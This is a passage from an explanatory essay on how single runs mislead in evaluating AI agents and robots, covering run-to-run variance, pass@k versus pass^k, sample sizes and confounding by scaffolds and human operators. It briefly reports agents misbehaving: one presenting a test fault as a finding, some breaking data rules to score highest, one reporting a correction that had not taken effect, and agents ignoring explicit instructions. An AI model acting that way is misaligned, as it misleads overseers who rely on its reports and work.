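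A spammer would not need the agent to succeed reliably. At $25 an attempt, even a 5% success rate means $500 per published app, excluding the cost of monitoring, and a failed submission does the spammer little harm. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple's security team about the result four weeks before publishing it. One run was enough to justify the warning, because spam is a problem even if most attempts fail.

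### Failures that have little to do with ability

People stepped in five times during the app experiment, but Kapoor and colleagues counted only one of these, the lost login details, against the agent. Apple deliberately blocks simulated mouse clicks on some security messages, so a person had to approve a login. Another time, the OpenClaw software crashed and someone had to restart it. Without help, either problem could have ended the run.

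Robots have incidental failures like these too, such as the seven runs at RoCKIn's Toulouse competition in which the robot didn't start. If something irrelevant blocks one run in five, even a flawless agent scores 80% over many runs, and an evaluator who tries it only once has a one-in-five chance of concluding that it can't do the task.

But which failures are incidental depends on the claim under test. A software crash is irrelevant to whether a model can prepare and submit an app, but highly relevant to whether a company can leave the agent alone for ten days. Apple's block on simulated clicks has nothing to do with an agent's skill at filling in forms, but a spammer would face it too, so anyone estimating the risk of spam should count it.

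Evaluators who sort failures into incidental and real ones after seeing the results can excuse almost any failure. They would do better to decide in advance which kinds of help to allow, as Kapoor and colleagues did for CAPTCHAs.

The opposite mistake is to treat a fault in the test as a discovery about the system. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an AI model making this mistake. The researchers gave models tasks from the daily work of their employer, the research group Epoch AI. For one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the other models could do. A human evaluator could easily make the same error, and would be unlikely to notice it without reading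 the logs.

### Two rejected papers

Technical obstacles don't explain the failures that Kirgis and colleagues reported in their test of AI research. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent receives the main question of a paper that isn't yet public, so it can't look up the answer, and tries to write its own paper answering it. The original authors, who have spent months on the same question, then grade the result as if reviewing it for a conference.

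The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8, again in OpenClaw, two such questions. One concerned the structure of the personas that language models take on and how far people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when the kind of data given to a model built for tables has changed. The reviewers gave the agents' papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto complained that one agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

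The agents did well at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but that didn't happen.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the research team spent more than a hundred hours on the logs. The team found that the agents began with sensible ideas, close to those the human authors had started with, but dropped them after tests too small to settle anything. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

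The agents also made poor use of criticism. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, whose comments included many of the objections that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed better data or a different approach. They left more than half of their budget for model use unspent, even though the researchers had encouraged them to use it. They ignored explicit instructions, and both papers ran over the nine-page limit.

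Two failures in two runs are compatible with a success rate as high as 78%. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would fail twice in a row one time in four. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the questions with a different model and scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex. Counting that run as a third failure lowers the upper limit only to 63%, and the calculation treats different questions and agents as repeats of one test.

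The way the agents failed is stronger evidence. Neither paper came close to acceptance, and the run with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all of the same faults. If the cause were bad luck, we would expect the runs to go wrong in different ways. The failures are also more informative because the researchers tried to prevent them. They extended the deadline by 24 hours when the first drafts fell short, and asked for a rewrite when the papers were unreadable.

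The logs are less conclusive about the underlying cause. After seeing agents commit too early in pilot runs, the researchers added a rule requiring agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second agent judged the exploration sufficient. The agents still committed too early. Because the rule had an exception, this was a weak test of whether more exploration would have helped, but it suggests that an instruction alone won't fix the problem. The researchers disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, showed poor judgement or became locked into their early conclusions.

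Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They had only five runs, including two pilots, and their two questions may not represent more routine research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kapoor and Narayanan add that they are known for their position in the debate over whether AI will soon improve itself, which could have influenced the work. They recruited collaborators with other views and describe the findings as tentative.

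These biases matter most for papers near the borderline. A reviewer who prefers her own method might turn a weak acceptance into a weak rejection, but she would be less likely to give an otherwise good paper a 1.

### What later tests add

Epoch AI has since tested a similar ability using a numerical score instead of reviewers' opinions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This result supports the verdict on the two rejected papers, although it too rests on a single human technique for comparison.

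Epoch's tests on its own daily work were broader. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles. The two best models met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it, and Hong and colleagues stress that 65% is not the share of tasks at which the models succeeded. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the newer models met the standard for employees either.

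OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports success rates for real work that the company's researchers give to agents. From March to October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed over that time. Researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, so the agents may have improved by less than the figures suggest.

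The rates also differ greatly between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). An evaluator who tried one task of each kind would most likely see a success and a failure. An evaluator who tried only one task could conclude either that agents are good at AI research or that they are bad at it.

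These results are compatible with the two rejections, because a task of a few hours is very different from an open question that takes months. The researchers whom OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgement, but their accounts suggest that this is changing. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex had helped to produce key insights about training for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. These accounts come from inside the company and not from a controlled test, but they concern the ability that the agents in the shadow evaluations seemed to lack.

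Other failures by AI systems have become outdated about as quickly as the result of the 2004 race. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, the best agent at first produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer models do substantially better. The testers also gave these models stronger scaffolds, so the improvement isn't due to the models alone.

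Anthropic's shopkeeping agent improved too, but remained unreliable. In the first phase of Project Vend, it lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, invented facts and excessive discounts. In the second phase, Anthropic reported that the agent made a profit every week, but journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* talked it into giving its stock away.

Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more shadow evaluations with newer models and better scaffolds. Their two rejections are evidence about Claude Opus 4.8, and to a lesser extent GPT-5.6 Sol, in mid-2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may or may not fail the same way.

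## How much would the result change if the run were repeated?

Claude Opus 4.8 made one graded attempt at each of Kirgis and colleagues' two research questions. If the researchers had restarted it from the same point, it might have written another weak paper or a much better one. Nobody knows, because runs of several days are expensive to repeat. But other researchers have repeated shorter tasks dozens of times, and one group of roboticists replayed a whole tournament.

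### Replaying RoboCup

In RoboCup's 2D simulation league, two teams of eleven software players compete through a central program called the soccer server. The server sends each player a partial view of the game and carries out its commands to turn, dash or kick. It also adds random noise to what the players see and do, so the same two teams can play twice and get quite different scores.

Because the whole game is software, researchers can rerun it as often as they like. In *Simulation leagues*, Budden, Wang and colleagues (2014) took the top eight teams from 2012 and the top eight from 2013, and had every pair within each group play about 1,000 games. With 28 pairs in a group, that came to about 28,000 games for each year's teams, which would take more than six months to play one after another at ten minutes each. The researchers then ranked the teams by the average points they took from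 each opponent, with three points for a win and one for a draw.

To compare this long-run ranking with the official one, they added up how many places each team had moved:

d = Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ is a team's official place and bᵢ is its place in the long-run ranking. Identical rankings have a distance of 0. For eight teams in random order, the average distance would be (8² − 1)/3 = 21, and a complete reversal would give 32.

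The distance for 2012 was 12:

| Team | Official place | Long-run place | Places moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helios | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| WrightEagle | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Marlik | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Gliders | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| GDUT | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| AUT | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Yushan | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| RobOTTO | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The official order was closer to the long-run order than a random order would be on average, but its distance from the long-run order was still more than half the average distance for a random order.

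Helios, the official champion, beat WrightEagle 4–1 at the tournament but finished second to it in the replays. When the two teams replayed their match, each won about 40% of the games, and both averaged 2.3 goals a game. WrightEagle finished ahead overall because it did slightly better against the other six teams.

Yushan had the worst luck, finishing seventh officially but third in the long run. It played only four games at this stage of the tournament. It lost one 3–2 to GDUT, which it beat in nearly three quarters of the replays, and drew another with Marlik, which it beat in about half. Two such results would hardly matter over a long season, but here they were half of Yushan's games.

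In 2013 the league switched to double elimination, in which a team that loses twice can no longer finish first. The distance was 12 again, and Axiom, officially fourth, came last in the replays. One reason is that football results don't always rank teams in a consistent order. In the 2013 replays, Yushan usually did better than Oxsy, Oxsy than Cyrus, and Cyrus than Yushan. So when each team plays only some of the others, its place depends on which opponents it meets as well as on how well it plays that day.

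Budden and colleagues proposed a format of 32 games, compared with 20 in 2012 and 16 in 2013. Every team would play every other team once. The top two would then play a final, the next two would play for third place, and so on down the table. Using this format, they calculated distances of 4 for 2012 and 6 for 2013, reductions of 67% and 50%. The paper's abstract gives reductions of 75% and 67%, but these don't match the rankings in the paper.

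Even the smaller reductions are somewhat overstated. Many pairs of teams had never met at the official tournaments, so the researchers filled in the missing games with averages from the replays, which pulled the new ranking towards the long-run one. In a fairer test, they drew results at random from the replays to simulate 10,000 tournaments in each format. The 32-game format still came closest to the long-run order, and double elimination did worst. RoboCup adopted the new format in 2014, and in a follow-up with the same main title, Budden and colleagues found a distance of 4 for that year's real tournament.

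The top of the table was much steadier than the middle. WrightEagle and Helios took the first two places in both rankings in both years. This fits Behnke's argument that chance is an unlikely explanation when the same team keeps winning, as Team Osaka did in the humanoid league. But WrightEagle and Helios had a large lead. In the 2012 long-run table, Helios averaged about 18 of a possible 21 points, and third-placed Yushan averaged 12. In 2013, the teams from third to sixth were within about 1.2 points of each other. A short tournament can identify a team that is far better than the rest, but it can't reliably rank closely matched teams.

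### Physical robots

Organizers can't rerun a desert race many times. The 2005 race between driverless vehicles took place once, and a small mechanical fault may have decided it.

R&D World's *It’s Not a Mirage* gives the winning time of Stanford's car, Stanley, as 6 hours, 53 minutes and 58 seconds. Carnegie Mellon Today's *Sandstorm and H1ghlander Take Second and Third in DARPA Grand Challenge* reports that Carnegie Mellon University's two vehicles came next, Sandstorm in 7 hours, 4 minutes and 50 seconds and H1ghlander in 7 hours and 14 minutes.

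H1ghlander had been a favourite and was doing well until its engine began to lose power in the middle of the race. The cause was unknown for twelve years, until Robohub's *DARPA challenge mystery solved and how to handle Robocar failures* (2017) reported that it was a small electronic controller for the fuel injectors, which may have been damaged when the vehicle rolled over. Pressing on the part made the engine lose power or fail. Robohub says H1ghlander lost by 11 minutes, but the official times put it about 20 minutes behind Stanley, and 11 minutes was roughly Sandstorm's margin.

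Twenty minutes is less than 5% of the winning time, so a healthy engine could easily have changed the winner. But rerunning the race the next morning might not have changed it, because H1ghlander would still have had the faulty part. To learn how good the team's design was, DARPA would have needed a second race with a repaired vehicle. Repeating a run shows how much the result varies between attempts, but not how much it depends on earlier accidents that affect every attempt.

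Robohub also describes a press demonstration of Volvo's system for avoiding collisions. The engineers had tested it extensively the night before, but they left a battery connected. The battery was flat by morning, and the demonstration failed in front of the journalists. The system's ability to avoid collisions had presumably not declined overnight.

The 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge finals gave each robot two runs, on separate days. In each run, the robot had an hour to attempt eight tasks, worth one point each: driving a vehicle, getting out of it, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall, crossing rubble or rough ground, climbing stairs, and completing a surprise task. Operators guided the robots remotely over a connection that DARPA deliberately made unreliable. Only a team's better run counted, and time broke ties.

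Carnegie Mellon's robot CHIMP would have won DARPA's robotics finals if they had ended after the first day. CHIMP fell over that day, but it got up by itself and completed all eight tasks in about 55 minutes. No other robot completed all eight that day. On the second day CHIMP did much worse, and two other robots completed every task in less time than CHIMP had needed on the first. The faster of them, from the South Korean university KAIST, took less than 45 minutes and won the $2 million first prize, while CHIMP came third.

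WPI-CMU, a joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, got nearly the same result on both days. Its robot completed seven of the eight tasks each time and never fell. The team still ranked below CHIMP because DARPA, like RoCKIn's organisers, counted only each team's best run.

Two runs are too few to show that CHIMP was erratic or that its rival was dependable. DARPA also changed the surprise task between the two days, so the runs were not exact repeats, and some failures came from operators' mistakes rather than from the robots.

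### Repeated runs of AI agents

Evaluators can control the conditions much more closely when they test an AI agent. They can restore the computer to exactly the same state before each run, and they don't have to worry about damaged engines or flat batteries. The results still vary, mainly because of how language models produce text.

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the model should write the same thing every time. But rounding differs slightly depending on how the computer groups its calculations, which can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely,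 this small difference can change which one the software picks.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much agents' scores vary between repeated runs. They tested twelve configurations, combining three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings. They ran each configuration ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent, for example, solved 28.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 32.4% in its best. If its developers had published the worst score first and the best score later, readers could have mistaken the 3.6-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

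A temperature of 0 didn't remove the variation, and in some configurations the scores varied more than at the usual setting.

The researchers also compared the text of the runs and found that they typically diverged within the first 1%. In one pair of runs, a model had to change how Django, a toolkit for building websites, handles pages of results. At a temperature of 0, the two runs began with 93 identical tokens. The model then searched for a particular piece of code in one run and looked through the source code more generally in the other. In the first run, it looked only in the file where the code seemed likely to be, then inserted its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the task.

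A single example can't show how often an early difference decides the outcome. Many runs that begin differently must end the same way, or the scores would vary far more than they did. The models were also weaker than the leading ones, and the best configurations solved about 64% of the tasks.

An agent's score on a single long task can vary enormously from one run to the next. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office jobs in real business software. Most of the jobs involve several programs and more than 100 steps. In one, an agent had to approve an employee's expense claim in a personnel system, record the bill and the payment in an accounting program, and log a completed task in a customer database. The researchers reset all the software before each run and gave credit for each part of the job that the agent got right.

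| Run | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Someone who saw only the first run would conclude that Qwen was far better than Gemini at this job, but the third run alone would lead to the opposite conclusion. On another job, about an employee's grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.21, 0.68 and 0. Shi and colleagues picked these two jobs to illustrate the problem, so they are probably more extreme than most. Some failures do recur, as Doubao's three identical scores show.

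### Why an average looks steadier than a single task

Scores varied by a few percentage points on SWE-bench Verified but dropped from 0.80 to 0.10 on one office job. Most of this difference comes from averaging rather than from differences between the agents.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task. Its score on that task is either 0 or 100%, so it always lands 50 points away from its average of 50%. Now suppose it attempts 500 such tasks. It will be lucky on some and unlucky on others, and most of the luck will cancel out. If the tasks are independent, the typical distance from the average shrinks by the square root of the number of tasks:

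50 / √500 ≈ 2.2 percentage points

Bjarnason and colleagues measured a slightly smaller typical spread, about 1.5 points, partly because agents nearly always solve some tasks and nearly always fail others.

With fewer tasks, less of the luck cancels out. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) used 20 small video games to test a scaffold that a model had revised for itself. The scaffold scored 53.6 in the first evaluation. The researchers later ran nine more evaluations without changing it, and the average of all ten was about 48.5. All ten scores were far above the 20.4 that the agent had scored before the revisions, so the improvement was real, but the first score overstated it by about five points.

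In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) show that an agent's average score can stay steady even when its results on individual tests vary between runs. They work for Explyt, which makes a coding agent. They ran one agent through 32 tests five times, using a mid-range model because they expected its results to vary. Its overall quality score, which combines automatic checks with another model's judgements, averaged 67.3 out of 100 and typically moved by less than one point between runs. Yet on the automatic checks, the agent passed 15 tests every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16, passing 41 of 80 attempts.

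The full set of tests would give nearly the same overall score each time it was run, even though half of the individual tests are unstable. Judging an agent by a single long project is roughly like picking one of those tests at random and running it once.

Results on long tasks may also vary more between runs because the steps depend on one another, so a mistake can affect later steps in a way it wouldn't in a benchmark made of separate tasks. In one SaaS-Bench job, Claude Opus 4.6 had to set up a company as a customer in an accounting program. It mistakenly created a record for a person instead, then attached the invoices and a payment to that record. The customer record was worth only 1 point out of 33, but the model lost 10 points because the later entries belonged to the wrong customer.

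On the other hand, a long task gives an agent more time to notice its mistakes and fix them. Bjarnason and colleagues suspect that longer runs vary more, but they leave the question to future work. The effect of length probably depends on whether the agent checks its work. In the expenses job, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that it had entered the wrong date on a bill and tried to correct it. It never checked whether the correction had worked, and it reported the right date at the end, though the wrong one was still in the system.

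### At least one success, or success every time

Repeated runs make it possible to ask two different questions about an agent. One is whether it can succeed at least once in several attempts, and the other is whether it will succeed every time. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k runs pass@k, and the chance that all k runs succeed pass^k. If an agent has the same chance p of succeeding in each run, and the runs are independent, then:

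pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

For an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, with five runs:

pass@5 = 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%

pass^5 = 0.6⁵ ≈ 8%

So the same agent will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, and will almost certainly fail at least once.

Pass@5 is a good guide to how useful an agent will be if a programmer can easily check its work and throw away bad attempts. If the agent issues refunds to customers and nobody checks them, pass^5 is closer to what the company needs to know. The DARPA Robotics Challenge counted the better of two runs, so it rewarded something like pass@2.

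Researchers calculate both figures for each task in a benchmark and then average them across tasks. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run. Its pass@5 (the chance of at least one success in five runs) was 52.9%, and its pass^5 (the chance of success in all five) was 15.5%. If the agent had had a 34.4% chance of solving every task, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 less than 1%. The real figures are much closer together because the tasks differed in difficulty. The agent could solve some of them reliably and almost never solved others.

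This also limits what anyone can infer about a single task from a benchmark score. An agent that scores 60% might have a 60% chance of succeeding at each task, or it might always succeed at 60% of the tasks and always fail the rest, in which case retrying a failed task would be pointless.

The best of several runs is the natural measure when researchers hope for a discovery, since they need a good idea only once. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) takes this view of its tests, in which agents try to improve machine-learning methods for scientific problems. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted each of six problems four times. Improvements that came from better engineering, such as starting from a stronger existing model, varied only modestly between runs. One problem's solution depended on a less obvious idea, a new way to state what the model should optimise, and the agent found it in two of the four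 runs. After a single run, a researcher could have concluded either that the idea was beyond the agent or that the agent would find it routinely.

The highest-scoring run sometimes breaks the rules, though. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. In 10 of 312 runs, the agent's program broke the rules about data, for instance by training on examples reserved for testing. Those 10 runs included the seven highest scores in the study.

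After Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka excluded the runs that broke the rules, the best of three attempts gave a noticeably better program than a single attempt, and further attempts helped less and less. But all the programs kept only about a third of their improvement on flights from the following year. Repeating a run under fixed conditions can't reveal this kind of weakness, because every repeat uses the same data.

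### Have agents become more reliable?

If newer agents nearly always did the same thing when a run was repeated, we would learn almost as much from one run as from a hundred. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents have become more consistent, using 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers tested each model on two benchmarks, with five runs per task. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. In GAIA, it answers questions that may require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning.

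The researchers checked whether repeated runs agreed. They also reworded the instructions, made some of the agent's tools fail, changed the format of its data, and asked it how confident it was in its answers. They combined the results into an overall reliability score. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but reliability improved much less, rising moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

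Most models coped well when a tool failed, but rewording an instruction changed the results of many. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. Newer models were better at estimating how likely they were to be right overall, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues measure how well repeated runs agree by computing (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent can therefore become less consistent as it improves. If its success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, and it returns to 0.64 only when the success rate reaches 90%. We should therefore expect some inconsistency from agents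 that have begun to solve tasks they used to fail. This is still a problem for anyone who has to rely on them, but it suggests that consistency may improve quickly once a task is well within an agent's reach.

*cua-speedrun* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. It got full marks on 42 tasks in every run, on two tasks in four of the five runs, and on six tasks in none. Its pass@5 (tasks solved at least once) was therefore 88% and its pass^5 (tasks solved every time) was 84%, a gap of 4 points. The gap was 37 points for the agent that solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Repeating a run of GPT-6 Astra on one of these OSWorld tasks would nearly always have given the same result.

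The OSWorld tasks were short, and the agent needed only about six batches of actions for each. The result shows that a strong agent can be very consistent on work that is easy for it, but not how consistent it would be on a week-long project, which evaluators usually choose because it is near the limit of what agents can do. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which used harder research tasks, about 54% of the variation in scores was noise between identical runs.

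### How many runs does a comparison need?

When two agents each try a task once, they often tie, and sometimes the worse one wins. With success rates of 70% and 50%, the better agent wins only 35% of the time (0.7 × 0.5).

More runs help, but slowly at first:

| Runs per agent | Better agent ahead | Tie | Worse agent ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 50% | 15% |
| 3 | 54% | 28% | 17% |
| 10 | 76% | 12% | 12% |
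| 93 | over 99% | under 1% | under 1% |

Going from one run to three slightly raises the chance that the worse agent will be ahead, because there are fewer ties. When one agent is ahead after three runs, it is still the worse one about a quarter of the time.

The figure of 93 comes from a standard calculation. Researchers usually want a test that would declare a difference no more than 5% of the time if the agents were equally good, and that has an 80% chance, called its power, of detecting a real difference of a given size. The number of runs needed for each agent is approximately:

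n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With rates of 0.5 and 0.7, the top of the fraction is about 3.72 and the bottom is 0.04, which gives 93.

Halving the gap requires about four times as many runs, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Bjarnason and colleagues found the same pattern for benchmark scores. At the typical noise they measured, detecting an improvement of two percentage points takes about 9 runs of the benchmark per agent, and detecting one point takes about 36. Each run covers 500 tasks, so even detecting the two-point improvement takes about 4,500 attempts by each agent.

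Choosing an agent takes fewer runs than proving that it is better. If a company ran each agent ten times and picked the one that was ahead, it would usually pick the better one, and it would lose little by picking the wrong one when two agents were nearly equal. A developer who announces that a new agent beats a rival should have stronger evidence.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran three agents 52 times each with a smaller model and 52 times each with a larger one from the same family. The larger model did better on average, by a margin very unlikely to be due to chance. But if they had run each model only once, the smaller one would have come out ahead 28% of the time. They estimate that it would take about 21 runs of each to detect the difference between the models, and between 39 and 113 to detect the largest differences they saw between agents using the same model. When they compared averages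 of three runs, the weaker combination of agent and model won between 28% and 44% of the time.

Their task was cheap to repeat, but a project like Anthropic's compiler cost about $20,000, so running each of two agents 93 times would cost about $3.7 million. Evaluators with less money can still detect very large differences. If one agent succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, fewer than ten runs of each are enough.

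## How much of a success belongs to the people who set up the system?

Running an agent 93 times gives a good estimate of how often it succeeds, but that success rate also depends on everything people did to prepare the agent. Suppose a company runs its own agent and a rival's 93 times each, and its own clearly wins. The company's engineers may have spent months learning which instructions and tools suit their own model, and only an afternoon on the rival's. More runs would make the lead more certain, but they wouldn't show whether it came from the model or from the engineers' work.

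Statisticians call this problem confounding. Two possible causes change together, so the result alone can't show how much each one contributed. In this invented example, two teams could each work with two models:

| | Team X's setup | Team Y's setup |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 45% |
| Model B | 75% | 50% |

Model B beats model A by 5 points with either setup, and team X's setup adds 25 points to either model. But if team X only runs model A, and team Y only runs model B, everyone else sees model A score 70% and model B score 50%, and concludes that model A is better by 20 points. To discover the mistake, someone has to run one of the missing combinations. With robots this takes a lot of work, because a team would have to learn to program and operate a second machine. With AI agents, a researcher can often swap the model inside a scaffold by changing one setting.

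### Seven teams, one robot

DARPA's Robotics Challenge incidentally provided the data for one row of such a table. DARPA wanted software experts without a robot to be able to take part, so in June 2013 it held a simulated contest and gave each of the best teams an Atlas, a six-foot humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics. Seven teams took an Atlas to the finals two years later.

| Team | Simulation, June 2013 | Trials, December 2013 (out of 32) | Finals, June 2015 (out of 8) | Overall place at the finals |
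|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHMC | 52 | 20 | 8 | 2nd |
| MIT | 34 | 16 | 7 | 6th |
| WPI-CMU | 39 | 11 | 7 | 7th |
| TRACLabs | 30 | 11 | 5 | 9th |
| ViGIR | 27 | 8 | 3 | 16th |
| TROOPER | 24 | 9 | 2 | 18th |
| HKU | 25 and 23 | 3 | 0 | joint last |

The simulation scores come from DARPA's *Members of Top Nine Software Teams Move Forward* (2013) and the trials scores from Hetherington (2013), in *DARPA Trials 2013*. WPI-CMU and ViGIR had other names in the simulation, and HKU grew out of two separate teams.

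Teams using the same type of robot, Atlas, covered the whole range of possible scores at the finals. Someone who watched only one team could have concluded that Atlas was useless for disaster work (from HKU) or ready for every task DARPA set (from IHMC).

Each team had only two runs at the finals, so luck could have produced some of the spread. But the order had hardly changed in the eighteen months since the trials. Adding up the places each team moved between the two events, as Budden and colleagues did for RoboCup, gives a total of 3, while a random order of seven teams would average 16. In the simulation, every team made 15 timed runs with the same virtual Atlas, whose hardware couldn't break, yet the nine best of the 26 teams still ranged from 52 points down to 23.

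Money doesn't fully explain the differences either. WPI-CMU's predecessor came second in the simulation, and IEEE Spectrum lists it among the teams without DARPA funding at the time. However, the other three unfunded teams in the top nine came seventh, eighth and ninth. DARPA also funded teams that did well at the trials, so early success may have helped produce later success.

The comparison shows that a robot's score can depend heavily on its team. The teams differed in software, operators, practice and budget all at once, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered. According to Engadget (2015), most of the teams, including MIT, replaced the software that came with the robot with their own.

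The robots weren't quite identical, either. Popular Science's *Robots Are Terrible At Driving Cars* describes the robots in the finals as lightly modified versions of Atlas. TRACLabs, for example, gave its robot a wooden stump for an arm because the robot had trouble reaching the accelerator. The robots also broke down often. WPI-CMU's went hours, or at most days, between failures, and its two electric forearms rarely worked at the same time. ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* attributes the two points WPI-CMU lost over the two days to a program design error and a faulty arm. The one-point gap between IHMC and WPI-CMU may therefore reflect little more than a broken part, but an eight-point gap would take many such failures to explain.

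The table also doesn't show how much a robot's body matters, since all seven teams had nearly the same one. To test that, one team would have to enter two different robots. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory almost did this, as it was building its own robot when it won an Atlas in the simulation, but it merged the two efforts and offered most of the winnings to other teams.

### The people at the controls

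The robots at the finals also had human operators. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected reports from the teams and studied videos of the runs for *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* They found that no robot was fully autonomous or fully remote-controlled. Typically, an operator marked an object such as a valve in the robot's camera images, and on many teams the software then worked out its position and size. The robot followed a plan that engineers had written for that task. Its software handled balance and planned the footsteps, which the operator could adjust.

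Although the operators had practised for months, each of the top six teams had at least one major operator error that caused a fall, a restart, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues entered the contest believing that the robots were the main problem and left believing that the operators were, though they also thought the operators were the source of the robots' good performance. A robot's score therefore reflects its operators' skill and mistakes, neither of which is much help in predicting how the robot would perform with other operators.

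Atkeson and colleagues had a stake in the results they analyzed. Most belonged to WPI-CMU, which finished seventh, just below the six teams whose operator errors they emphasize. They wrote partly to settle an argument with Carnegie Mellon's other team about why its robot, CHIMP, was so much less consistent than theirs. CHIMP's operators were trying for a fast time, while WPI-CMU's deliberately went slowly, and some people claimed that CHIMP would have been just as consistent at the slower pace.

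The evidence partly supports that claim. Atkeson and colleagues found no sign that any robot fell because it moved too fast, but the teams' reports suggested that hurrying caused trouble for the operators. If it did, part of the difference in consistency between two very different robots came from a decision about tactics. The reports were voluntary, though, and a team may find it easier to admit that someone pressed the wrong button than that its design was poor.

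*Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) covers the operators of 20 of the 23 teams, which let outside researchers into their control rooms. Teams tended to do better when they divided the work between operator and robot according to what each did well, and when they combined data from several sensors in the operator's display. This correlation across 20 teams has its own confounding problem, since a team with good engineers will probably build both a better display and a better robot.

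Teams could reach the same score with very different amounts of human control. The Robot Report describes how nine people controlled the robot of Germany's team NimbRo during different tasks, one of them with a virtual-reality headset, whereas MIT had designed its robot to do much more on its own. Both teams completed seven tasks. DARPA was testing whether people and robots together could do disaster work, so it had no reason to score them differently. But the scores didn't measure how capable the robots were without human help.

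### What people supply to an AI agent

AI evaluators call the corresponding work "elicitation", which covers whatever people do to get a system to perform its best. Elicitation for an agent has at least six parts, and each can raise or lower the result.

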